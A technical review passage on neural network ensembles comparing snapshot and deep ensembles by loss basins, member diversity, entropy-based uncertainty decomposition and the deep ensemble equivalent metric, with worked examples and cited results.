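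The gap between the samples and the independent networks was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks, and the plots for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet showed the same pattern. A test on an easy dataset can therefore make an ensemble that takes little compute look almost as good as a deep ensemble.

In another experiment, they built a curved low-loss path between two independent networks and compared the predictions along it with those at the two ends. The predictions changed along the path even though accuracy stayed nearly constant. One connected region of low loss can therefore contain very different functions, so a flat loss is no evidence of similar predictions.

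A random seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training images. Fort and colleagues varied them separately and found that changing either one made the predictions more diverse, but changing the initial weights had the larger effect. A deep ensemble should therefore vary both, as in the original method.

None of these checkpoints came from a run with restarts, so the main experiments don't settle the question for snapshot ensembles. In an appendix, Fort and colleagues ran a closer test with cSGLD, the noisy variant of the snapshot schedule, using its developers' code. They trained a ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 epochs, from three initialisations, and compared networks from different cycles of one run with networks from separate runs. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles were significantly less diverse than networks from separate runs,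 though Fort and colleagues considered their diversity good in absolute terms.

The experiment was small, and cSGLD is not identical to a snapshot ensemble. But the experiment directly compared the predictions of cyclic and independent members, which Huang and colleagues did not do. Its result is also consistent with their finding that six snapshots were about as accurate as two independent networks.

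### Why one run stays close

Frankle and colleagues offer part of the explanation. They trained a network up to some step, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own image order and random image alterations. Then they measured the barrier between the two trained networks.

When they made the copies at the very start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one for handwritten digits. So even identical initial weights didn't keep the copies together. But if the copies shared only a short period of training, the barrier disappeared:

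| Network | Dataset | Shared training after which no barrier remained |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use test error. When error is measured on the training images, one of the two ImageNet networks reached this point later, and the other, Inception-v3, did not reach it at any step that Frankle and colleagues tried.

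Copies made late also have less time to move apart, which could have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and gave both copies a full-length run. The barriers were the same, so the early training itself must have determined the basin.

The results of Frankle and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that the members of a five-cycle snapshot ensemble share a basin. The first member is saved after 20% of the run, which on CIFAR-10 is far beyond the point from which their copies stayed together. However, they compared two copies with a common ancestor, whereas successive snapshots are ancestor and descendant. Also, the barrier for ResNet-20 vanished at step 2,000, when the learning rate was still at its initial value, since the first drop came at step 32,000. Restarting the schedule at step 2,000 therefore made training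 longer but didn't suddenly raise the rate, whereas a snapshot restart does.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied how large a change is needed to separate two training runs. They trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the same images in the same order, and changed the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier between the two copies. After 0.5% of training, the effect of such small changes had shrunk greatly. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still created a barrier.

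A late restart can therefore take a network to a new basin if it moves the weights far enough. Researchers have to measure whether a given learning rate does this for each network. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations, which is further evidence that two members can share a basin without being identical.

### What separate runs learn

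Knowing that the members share a basin does not tell us what they have failed to learn. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes an account based on the features in the data. Most photographs of cars show wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is enough to recognise a car. A few show only some of these features, such as a photograph taken from the front, where the wheels may not be visible.

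Their simplest example has two classes with two features each:

- In 80% of the images, both features of the correct class are present.
- In 10%, only the first feature is present.
- In the remaining 10%, only the second feature is present.
- Every image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, at a tenth of the strength.

Early in training, a network learns one of the two features for each class, depending on its random initial weights. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Once the network classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, the image has almost no further influence on the weights. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing feature, so it memorises them from their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set but only 90% on new images.

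A second network with different initial weights has an even chance of learning the other feature. Five independent networks have a 94% chance of learning both features of a given class between them. A network that has learned the feature in a difficult image responds to it strongly, while the others detect only the faint trace of the wrong class, so the averaged prediction is usually correct.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this result for two-layer networks and data built this way. If a share $\mu$ of the images lacks one of the features, a single network has an error rate between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, and a large enough ensemble has one of at most $0.01\mu$. With $\mu = 20\%$, as in the example, the error rate falls from about 10% to at most 0.2%.

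The proof covers simplified networks and synthetic data, so its relevance to real ensembles depends on experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-34 networks and found that they relied on different parts of the same car images. On CIFAR-100, the ten averaged 71.7% accuracy, while their ensemble reached 76.9%. The members' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so the gain can't have come from compensating for a few badly trained ones. Extra size doesn't explain it either, because training the sum of ten networks as one large model gave only 68.9%.

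They also trained networks on reduced inputs, consisting of an eighth of the channels from a middle layer of an existing network. For one ResNet on CIFAR-100, this lowered single-network accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%, but ensemble accuracy only from 80.3% to 78.8%. The ensemble evidently recovered much of what its members lacked. On artificial data without multiple features per class, ensembles brought no clear improvement.

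On this account, a snapshot ensemble can miss structure in the data. Suppose the first snapshot recognises cars by their wheels. The next cycle starts from weights that already detect wheels and classify most training cars correctly, so further training does little to make the network detect headlights. All the snapshots may then fail on a car without visible wheels, even though the training set contained such cars. An independently trained network could learn to detect headlights first.

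Allen-Zhu and Li did not study restarts, so applying their work to snapshots is an inference. A high learning rate might damage the wheel detector enough for another feature to take its place, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

### Do restarts reach new solutions?

In 2017, Huang and colleagues measured test error along the straight line between the weights of their snapshots. For a DenseNet-40 with a restart learning rate of 0.2, they interpolated between the final snapshot, which was the sixth, and each earlier one. Most of the earlier snapshots appeared to lie in a different minimum from the final one. In the control run without restarts, the last two intermediate checkpoints were in the same minimum as the final network.

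Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) examined this claim in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, using a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They doubled the cycle length after each restart and compared the networks from epochs 30, 70 and 150, each saved just before a restart or at the end of training. The training loss rose between the last network and each of the earlier two, but showed no such rise in a run without restarts.

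However, when they mapped the loss over a flat slice through the networks from epochs 70 and 150, the two did not appear to lie in different basins. The validation loss was lower between them than at either network. They concluded that it may be an oversimplification to describe a network as settling into one minimum after another.

The two results need not conflict. Gotmare and colleagues used a different architecture and restarted at a learning rate of 0.05, a quarter of the rate in the DenseNet experiment. Restarting at a lower rate should move the weights less. Whether a barrier appears can also depend on the data, since they found one between the same two networks on training images but not on validation images. The idea that each cycle reaches a different solution remains popular, and *q0* (2026), a paper on pretraining, uses it to justify saving a snapshot after each cycle.

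Ashukha and colleagues agree with Huang and colleagues. They think snapshot ensembles and cSGLD explore several modes, partly because these ensembles kept improving on CIFAR as they gained members, while methods confined to one solution levelled off. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the quality of the averaged predictions rather than differences between members. On ImageNet the snapshot ensembles also levelled off, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of schedule.

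Lion and colleagues, by contrast, read the interpolation plots of Huang and colleagues as showing that snapshots from later cycles share a basin. The original text doesn't support this reading well, because its remark about late checkpoints sharing a minimum is about the control run without restarts. But Huang and colleagues claim only that most of the cyclic snapshots are in other minima, so there may be exceptions.

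Strong restarts can carry a network over a barrier, and snapshots differ from one another more than checkpoints from an ordinary run do. But crossing a barrier is not equivalent to starting from a new initialisation, and in the one direct comparison of predictions, cyclic members were less diverse than independent ones. A developer therefore can't assume that five cycles have found five different solutions, or only one.

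### How much variety one basin can hold

Lion and colleagues approached the problem from the other side in 2024. Instead of trying to leave a basin, they asked how good an ensemble can be if all its members stay in one. They built ensembles of five ResNet20 networks in several ways:

- *Deep ensemble:* five independent runs.
- *Branched runs:* one shared run up to epoch 40 of 190, then five separate continuations with different image orders.
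- *Checkpoints of one run:* one long run with a constant learning rate after the first 190 epochs, saved every 190 epochs.
- *Distilled members:* five runs that start from the same early point, each trained mainly to reproduce the outputs of a different independent network.

The branched runs and the checkpoints had the same training budget as the deep ensemble. For the distilled members, Lion and colleagues first had to train a deep ensemble to copy. As a control, they also added the copying objective to the training of independent networks. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were:

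| | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.7 points |
| Branched runs | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.4 points |
| Checkpoints of one run | – | 74.95% | – |
| Distilled, one basin | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.2 points |
| Distilled, independent | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.2 points |

The blending test confirmed which members shared a basin. Random blends of the independent networks were on average 68 points less accurate than the networks themselves, while blends of the branched, checkpoint and single-basin distilled members were slightly more accurate than the individual members.

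With ordinary training, ensembles whose members stayed in one basin were more than two points less accurate than ensembles of independently trained members. The branched members were individually as good as the independent ones, so the ensembles were less accurate because their members were too similar. Branching earlier made the members more diverse, but branching early enough put them in different basins. On CIFAR-10, branched runs reached 94.17% and the deep ensemble 94.43%, a gap of only 0.26 points. The gap was three points on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

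The checkpoints did worst, but they came from a long run in which Lion and colleagues deliberately left out restarts so that the network would stay in its basin. The result therefore doesn't apply to snapshot ensembles, which use restarts and might do better.

The distilled ensemble nearly matched the deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues correctly conclude from this that one basin can contain a very good ensemble. The result is weaker evidence that the ensemble's members are diverse, because copying another network also made each member about two points more accurate. Averaging the members added only 2.2 points, no more than it added for the branched runs.

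Stronger members leave less for averaging to improve, so it is fairer to compare each single-basin ensemble with independent networks trained in the same way. With ordinary training, averaging the branched runs produced 51% of the gain from averaging independent networks (2.4 against 4.7 points). With distillation, averaging the single-basin members produced 69% of the corresponding gain (2.2 against 3.2 points). Lion and colleagues tested ResNet20 and a vision transformer, a different type of image network, on three datasets each. In all six cases, the single-basin ensemble achieved a larger share of the independent networks' gain with distillation (65–87%) than with ordinary training (49–72%).

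A basin can therefore hold more diverse members than ordinary training finds there, though not as diverse as independent networks. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, in which a network can represent the features it missed, but the labels alone provide no training signal for learning them. Another network's outputs provide that signal because they contain traces of the missing features.

Before turning to distillation, Lion and colleagues tried to bring independent networks into one basin by reordering their neurons. If the permutation hypothesis is right, this should be possible, and success would have produced a single-basin ensemble exactly as diverse as the original. Their algorithm aligned each network with the first, but the others remained separated from one another. A version that aligned all five together still left an average accuracy loss from blending of 41 points on CIFAR-100,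 down from 68, and 15 points on CIFAR-10, down from 72.

This failure does not refute the hypothesis. The algorithm's search is approximate, so it may have missed a better order. The hypothesis also concerns sufficiently wide networks, and these may have been too narrow. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, reordering did not lower the barriers between slightly altered copies at all. They consider it likely that the copies had learned different functions, but they cannot rule out a better alignment either.

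Whether a perfect alignment exists would matter little to someone building an ensemble. If one did, independent networks would share a basin and still make different mistakes, so the number of basins would not equal the number of solutions. Distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to build such an ensemble either, because it requires training the independent networks first.

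## How similar members distort the uncertainty estimate

When the members of an ensemble make similar predictions, averaging them removes less of their error, and an uncertainty estimate based on their differences is too low.

### How much variance averaging removes

Take a single photograph and the probability that a trained network gives to cat. If a developer repeated the whole procedure many times, with new training data and new random seeds, this probability would vary. Let $s$ be its variance for each member, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two members of the same ensemble across the repeats. The variance of the average of $M$ members combines $M$ variances of $s$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $rs$:

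$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{Ms + M(M-1)\,rs}{M^2} = s\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

Averaging ten members leaves 82% of a single network's variance if the correlation $r$ between members is 0.8, and 28% if it is 0.2. One can think of $r$ as the share of the variance that comes from causes common to all the members. Averaging can't reduce that share, so at 0.8 even a million members would leave 80% of the variance. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data. Snapshots also share their initial weights and early training, so their correlation should be higher.

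A high correlation also hides this remaining variance. The members' variance around their own average, calculated with the usual division by $M-1$, is $s(1-r)$ in expectation:

| Correlation between members | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left in the average of ten | 10% | 28% | 55% | 82% | 100% |
| Variance visible among the members | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

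Anyone who judges the uncertainty by how much the members differ will therefore be most confident where averaging has helped least.

The formula assumes equal variances and equal correlations, which is only roughly true of snapshots, since later ones are usually more accurate. It also leaves out bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. In the general version for squared error, which Gillis and Trappenberg include in their survey, averaging divides the variance by $M$, multiplies the covariance by $1-1/M$ and leaves the bias unchanged. The correlation $r$ is taken across repeated training runs, with the photograph held fixed. Huang and colleagues calculated their plotted correlations between snapshots across many photographs, so those can't be used as $r$.

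### Splitting the entropy

For classifiers, researchers usually measure uncertainty with entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement term}}$$

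By convention, the first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second, the disagreement term, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the previous section. Many papers call it the mutual information, because it measures how much knowing which member made a prediction reveals about the predicted class.

Here are two ensembles of two members looking at the same photograph, with only cat and dog as classes. The entropies use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat:

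| Members' probabilities for cat | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.468 | 0.205 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.003 |

Suppose that two independent training runs would produce the first pair, while two snapshots from one run produce the second. Using the snapshots instead of the independent runs raises the ensemble's confidence from 0.60 to 0.875, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty falls almost to zero, even though the photograph is just as hard and the training data contain no more information about it.

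### Why ordinary test scores can miss the problem

Temperature scaling can correct the excess confidence on average, but it applies the same temperature to every image. If the snapshots give 0.875 on both a hard photograph and an easy one, they still give equal probabilities after scaling.

Suppose that 5% of a two-class test set consists of hard photographs like this one, of which 60% show cats. The other 95% are easier, and 87.5% of them show cats. An ensemble of independent networks assigns cat exactly these probabilities, 0.60 and 0.875, while the snapshots assign it 0.875 on every photograph. A temperature of 1.07 lowers the snapshots' probability to 0.861, the overall share of cats, so their calibration error is zero. Both ensembles always predict cat, so they have the same accuracy. The negative calibrated log-likelihood is 0.403 for the snapshots and 0.392 for the independent networks,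 a gap that might not be detectable on a small test set. Yet the snapshots are still 86% confident on the hard photographs, where their predictions are right only 60% of the time.

If half of the test set were hard, the scores would be 0.576 and 0.525, and the difference would be easy to see. In-domain scores therefore reflect missing disagreement, but only in proportion to how often it matters on ordinary data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe calibration after training as having "no epistemic awareness" and add that it gets worse when the data change.

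Three symptoms are worth checking for:

- Scores level off after a few members. With a correlation of 0.8, going from two members to ten lowers the remaining variance only from 90% to 82%. With 0.2, it falls from 60% to 28%. Every ensemble levels off eventually, so the curve needs one from independent networks beside it.
- The disagreement term is hardly higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, which means that the members are making the same mistakes. Wrong labels and ambiguous images cause some of this in deep ensembles too.
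- Confidence stays high when the inputs change, for example when someone blurs the test images or adds noise.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

In 2019, Fort and colleagues measured how much members differ on inputs from outside the training distribution. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. No CIFAR-10 class fits a house number, so the members should differ widely. With five networks from each method, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for networks from one training trajectory. For samples around a single solution, it was 0.155 with random steps, 0.087 with a low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 with a diagonal Gaussian, which treats the weights as unrelated. The printed formula sums the members' divergences instead of averaging them, so these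 figures are comparable with one another but perhaps not with those in other papers.

Fort and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity. Independent networks differed most from one another, and their lead over the other methods was larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. Fort and colleagues argue that averaging similar functions does not reduce overconfidence. They use this to explain why, in a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, deep ensembles did better than other methods when the data changed.

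Combining independent training with sampling around each solution gave better results than independent training alone on CIFAR-10-C and corrupted ImageNet images, so an ensemble can benefit from variety within basins as well as between them.

A comparison from 2026, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, used a ResNet-18 and the same kinds of test data. Besides BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, it covered deep ensembles and dropout:

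| | Single network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Divergence, strongest corruption | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Divergence, SVHN | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, strongest corruption | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Accuracy, strongest corruption | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |

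BatchEnsemble's members hardly differed even on house numbers, and its calibration was close to that of a single network. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated. Independent training reduces overconfidence on changed data, but the deep ensemble's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average under the strongest corruption.

More disagreement doesn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar images either. Dropout's members differed 12 times as much as BatchEnsemble's, but its AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 was 0.884, no better than the single network's 0.893. The deep ensemble reached 0.924.

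None of these experiments included a snapshot ensemble with restarts. Gillis and Trappenberg rate its diversity as intermediate and its performance on out-of-domain data as medium, but direct tests are scarce, so they inferred the performance rating from the structure of the method. The rating is a reasonable guess, but a developer who relies on snapshots for out-of-domain data should test them on it directly.

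### How quickly a shared history reduces the spread

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured more precisely how much shared training hurts an ensemble. They trained small byte-level language models. They took copies of a partly trained model, continued training each on the remaining text in a different order, and compared these branches with fully independent runs. Their measure, the spread, is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the combined prediction. They combined predictions by averaging log-probabilities, which makes the spread closely related to the disagreement term.

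If the branches share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the fraction of the independent runs' spread that they lose is approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Ensemble members that share the first 10% of training lose about 31% of their spread, and members that share half lose 63%. Sharing 90% would lose 82%, but this is an extrapolation, since the latest branches tested split off after 62.5% of training.

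Frankle and colleagues found that two copies of an image network stayed in one basin if they split after a fairly early point in training. But the spread shrinks gradually, so any amount of shared training reduces it. Lion and colleagues' branched image networks shared 21% of their training and kept 51% of the accuracy gain from independent training on CIFAR-100. The formula predicts that 57% of the spread remains after the same share of joint training. The models and measures differ, so the close match may be luck.

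The formula doesn't apply directly to snapshots, because they are successive points on one training path and each restart raises the learning rate. But it supports the suspicion that independence lost early in training is hard to regain.

### Whether disagreement measures what the ensemble doesn't know

This section has treated low disagreement among similar members as an error in the estimate, which assumes that disagreement among independent members gives a roughly correct estimate. Jain and Bates (2025) make a good case for this assumption in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*.

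They start from a bootstrap estimate. Many times over, they give the training examples random weights and train networks on the reweighted data, then compute the disagreement term across all the networks. They prove that, with enough data, the result matches the Bayesian mutual information between the network weights and the label. The proof assumes that some setting of the network weights is exactly right and that the data can identify it, which they admit is doubtful for neural networks.

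By training several networks on each reweighted dataset, they could separate the effect of the random seed from the effect of the data. They did this on four classification tasks:

| | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's term relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The seed part was always larger, and a deep ensemble captured most of it. The two also ranked the test inputs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. These ratios imply that a deep ensemble's disagreement term is roughly 54–78% of the full bootstrap estimate. It misses the part that comes from which examples are in the training set. A snapshot ensemble also keeps the initial weights fixed, so it probably captures less.

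Even the full bootstrap estimate misses errors that all the members share. The classifier from the first section gives cat, dog and fox one third each on every photograph. Ten copies of it agree perfectly, so the disagreement term is zero and the entropy split counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though someone could remove most of it by looking at the photographs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this point about networks that are too small for their task. Comparing such networks with each other cannot reveal what none of them can represent.

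Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the networks are large enough but the training data lack the necessary information. All the training examples are of one type, and their labels are coin flips. For a second type of input, a hidden switch determines whether 90% or 10% of the labels are 1. The training examples contain no information about the switch, so the best prediction for the second type is a 50% probability of 1. The total entropy of that prediction is 0.693 nats. Knowing the switch's position would reduce the entropy to 0.325 nats, so the epistemic part is 0.368 nats.

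Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Early in training, their disagreement term was 0.231. After 3,000 times as much training, it was 0.00035, while the true value was still 0.368, because all the members had learned to answer 50%. Those probabilities were correct, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem and recalibration would not fix it. A developer would conclude from the low disagreement that the outcome is random, and would not learn otherwise from more examples of the first type, although a few examples of the second type would largely settle it.

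Young's theory for this result covers networks trained on many related problems until they converge on one best prediction. An ordinary deep ensemble learns from one fixed dataset. Young also analyses a simplified version of that case, using linear models with more weights than training examples. In these models, doubling the scale of the random initial weights quadruples the members' variance, although the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. Real networks lie somewhere between the two cases, so neither result shows how large the error is for a typical image classifier. Together they show that the members' disagreement depends partly on how they are trained.

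Raising disagreement is therefore a poor goal in itself. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty that pushed members apart during training. The spread grew at every model size, but the members became less accurate, which largely cancelled the extra gain from combining them.

### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied why disagreement often falls in larger networks. He split 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and treated each group's average as a single member. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on SVHN images collapsed and became somewhat less useful for detecting those images. The formula at the start of this section explains the collapse. Averaging removes the differences between independent networks, so the averages of two large groups are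 nearly the same.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally, because it averages over many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, the disagreement term fell as the networks became wider, although accuracy hardly changed. He also extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. This is consistent with his explanation but, as he says, doesn't prove it. Despite the lower disagreement, the wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing.

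In language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread between members shrinks slowly with model size, while the error shared by all members shrinks faster. For one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 31% and the shared error by 42%. The uncertainty estimate based on the spread therefore gets smaller but covers a growing share of the models' epistemic uncertainty. The size of that share depends on how predictable the text is in principle, which can only be estimated.

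Some of the shrinkage comes from the entropy split itself, which divides total entropy into the members' mean entropy and a disagreement term. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of the two. Suppose five members classify an image as cat or dog and give cat an average probability of 0.98. The total entropy is 0.098 nats. The disagreement term is largest when four members are certain of cat and the fifth gives it 0.90, but it is still only 0.033, and the mean member entropy is 0.065. With ten members, the maximum disagreement is 0.048. With 50, it can reach the full 0.098, when one member is certain of dog and the rest are certain of cat.

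When an ensemble of five is this confident, the split therefore necessarily assigns most of the uncertainty to noise, whatever its real cause. Christensen and colleagues show that such limits apply when the mean member entropy is at most $\ln 2 / M$, or 0.139 nats for five members. They prove the exact shape of the boundary only for two classes. Larger networks are usually more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range.

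In experiments with image networks of 4 to 41 million weights, both the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty estimate fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20% in the largest. The larger networks were still better at detecting classes left out of training. The supposedly aleatoric part was often more useful for this than the epistemic part, so the split had not cleanly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Small ensembles also underestimate the disagreement term on average, even when their members are independent.

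The disagreement term can also be small when members predict different classes but spread their probabilities over several. Suppose three members give cat, dog and fox probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Each predicts a different class, but the disagreement term is only 0.069, a third of its value for the pair that gave cat 0.90 and 0.30. Gillis and Trappenberg review alternatives that average the divergence between every pair of members. The version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is more sensitive to such differences, but a single near-zero probability can dominate it. A version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded but less sensitive. They do not name a best measure for detecting out-of-domain data, because the best choice depends on the ensemble and on how the data have changed.

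A threshold on the disagreement term is therefore specific to one network size, number of members and training method. If a developer replaces five small networks with five large ones and keeps the old threshold, fewer inputs will exceed it, even if the new ensemble predicts them no more accurately. The same happens when snapshots replace independent networks. In either case, the developer has to reset the threshold using labelled examples of the inputs it should flag.

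## Comparing nine methods by their worth in independent networks

It's hard to choose between ensembles using raw scores. On ImageNet, 50 snapshots have a negative calibrated log-likelihood of 0.830, and five independent networks have 0.823. That gap of 0.007 may be trivial, or it may take several more networks to close. The same gap would mean something different on CIFAR-10, where the best scores are around 0.1. In their 2020 study, Ashukha and colleagues therefore converted each score into a number of independently trained networks, which they called the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE).

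### The deep ensemble equivalent

The DEE of an ensemble is the size of the deep ensemble that has the same calibrated log-likelihood. If averaging 100 networks gives a DEE of 5, then five independent networks of the same architecture would have done as well. For a method $m$ with $k$ members, the definition is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

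where CLL is the mean calibrated log-likelihood and DE stands for deep ensemble. Deep ensembles come only in whole sizes, so straight lines between neighbouring sizes fill the gaps. *Fast Ensembling with Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2024), a later paper that uses the score, gives the interpolation as a formula. Let $N_l$ be the negative log-likelihood of $l$ independent networks and $N_m$ that of the method, and let $s$ be the largest size at which the deep ensemble is no better than the method. Then

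$$\mathrm{DEE} = s + \frac{N_s - N_m}{N_s - N_{s+1}}$$

Here are the scores of the independent networks on ImageNet:

| Independent networks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative calibrated log-likelihood | 0.935 | ≈0.870 | ≈0.846 | ≈0.832 | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |

Ashukha and colleagues print only the values for 1, 5, 10 and 50 networks. The other three can be estimated from the DEE scores of other ensembles. For example, ten snapshots have a log-likelihood score of 0.843 and a DEE of 3.2.

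The 50 snapshots score 0.830, between the scores of four and five networks, so their DEE is 4 + 0.002/0.009, or 4.2. Without the values for two to four networks, a straight line from one network to five would give 4.75, which is too high because the second network improves the score about seven times as much as the fifth.

The conversion works only if deep ensembles keep improving as they grow, which in theory they do on average. *JUCAL* points out that an ensemble's negative log-likelihood is never higher than the average for its members. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30, their average loss is 0.65, but the loss of their averaged prediction, 0.60, is 0.51. The same argument extends to larger ensembles, because the prediction of five networks is the average of the predictions from the five possible groups of four. This improvement holds before temperature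 scaling and on average over the choice of networks, so a measured curve can still worsen slightly in places.

Deep ensembles of the same size also vary, depending on which networks they contain. Ashukha and colleagues show this with an upper and a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{DEE}^{\mathrm{upper/lower}}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \mp \sigma_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

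The upper bound uses deep ensembles one standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{DE}}$ worse than average, which need more networks to match the method. The lower bound uses ensembles one standard deviation better than average. For five networks on ImageNet, the standard deviation is 0.002. If it is the same for four, the 50 snapshots have bounds of about 4.0 and 4.4. These bounds leave out variation between snapshot runs, which would take repeated runs to measure.

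DEE is at least 1 by definition, even for ensembles that are worse than a single network. One sample from the K-FAC Laplace approximation has a log-likelihood score of 0.988 on ImageNet, compared with 0.935 for a single network (lower is better), but its DEE is 1.0. *Fast Ensembling with Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* instead extends the line through the scores for one and two networks to values below 1, which would give this sample a DEE of about 0.2.

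### What the study compared

Ashukha and colleagues used four architectures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: VGG16, ResNets with 110 and 164 layers, and a WideResNet. They trained 128 independent networks for each of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset, 1,024 in total, and 50 ResNet50s for ImageNet. The CIFAR networks trained for 300 epochs, or 400 for VGG16. They took the other settings from earlier work but trained for longer because they found that the shorter runs left every model underfitted.

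The nine methods were deep ensembles, snapshot ensembles, cyclical SGLD, fast geometric ensembling (FGE), SWAG, dropout, variational inference, the K-FAC Laplace approximation and test-time augmentation. The last alters the image instead of the weights, so the study combined it with the other eight. SWAG, cyclical SGLD and dropout have no ImageNet scores, and dropout's CIFAR scores cover only VGG16 and the WideResNet.

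All methods used the same weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The Bayesian methods were therefore approximating the same posterior.

### Sampling weights around one solution

Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation all produce ensemble members by adding noise to one trained network. They differ in where the noise goes and how its size is set.

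Developers normally use dropout only in training. To get an ensemble, they leave it on for predictions and pass the same image through the network repeatedly, dropping different neurons each time. In VGG16, Ashukha and colleagues applied dropout only before the first two fully connected layers near the output, with a probability of 0.5, because more dropout layers made the network worse. All members of the ensemble therefore extract the same features from the image and differ only in how they combine them.

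Variational inference learns its bell curves, one for each weight, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y^* \mid x, \omega)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\right)$$

where $q$ is the set of bell curves and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. The first term rewards fitting the training labels and favours narrow curves, since random changes to a good set of weights usually make the fit worse. The second term keeps the curves close to the much wider prior. In the standard method β is 1, but deep networks then tend to underfit. Ashukha and colleagues started from a trained network and reduced β to 0.0001 for VGG16 and the ResNets, and to 0.00001 for the WideResNet. With so little pressure to widen, the curves can stay narrow, and the sampled networks are then nearly the same.

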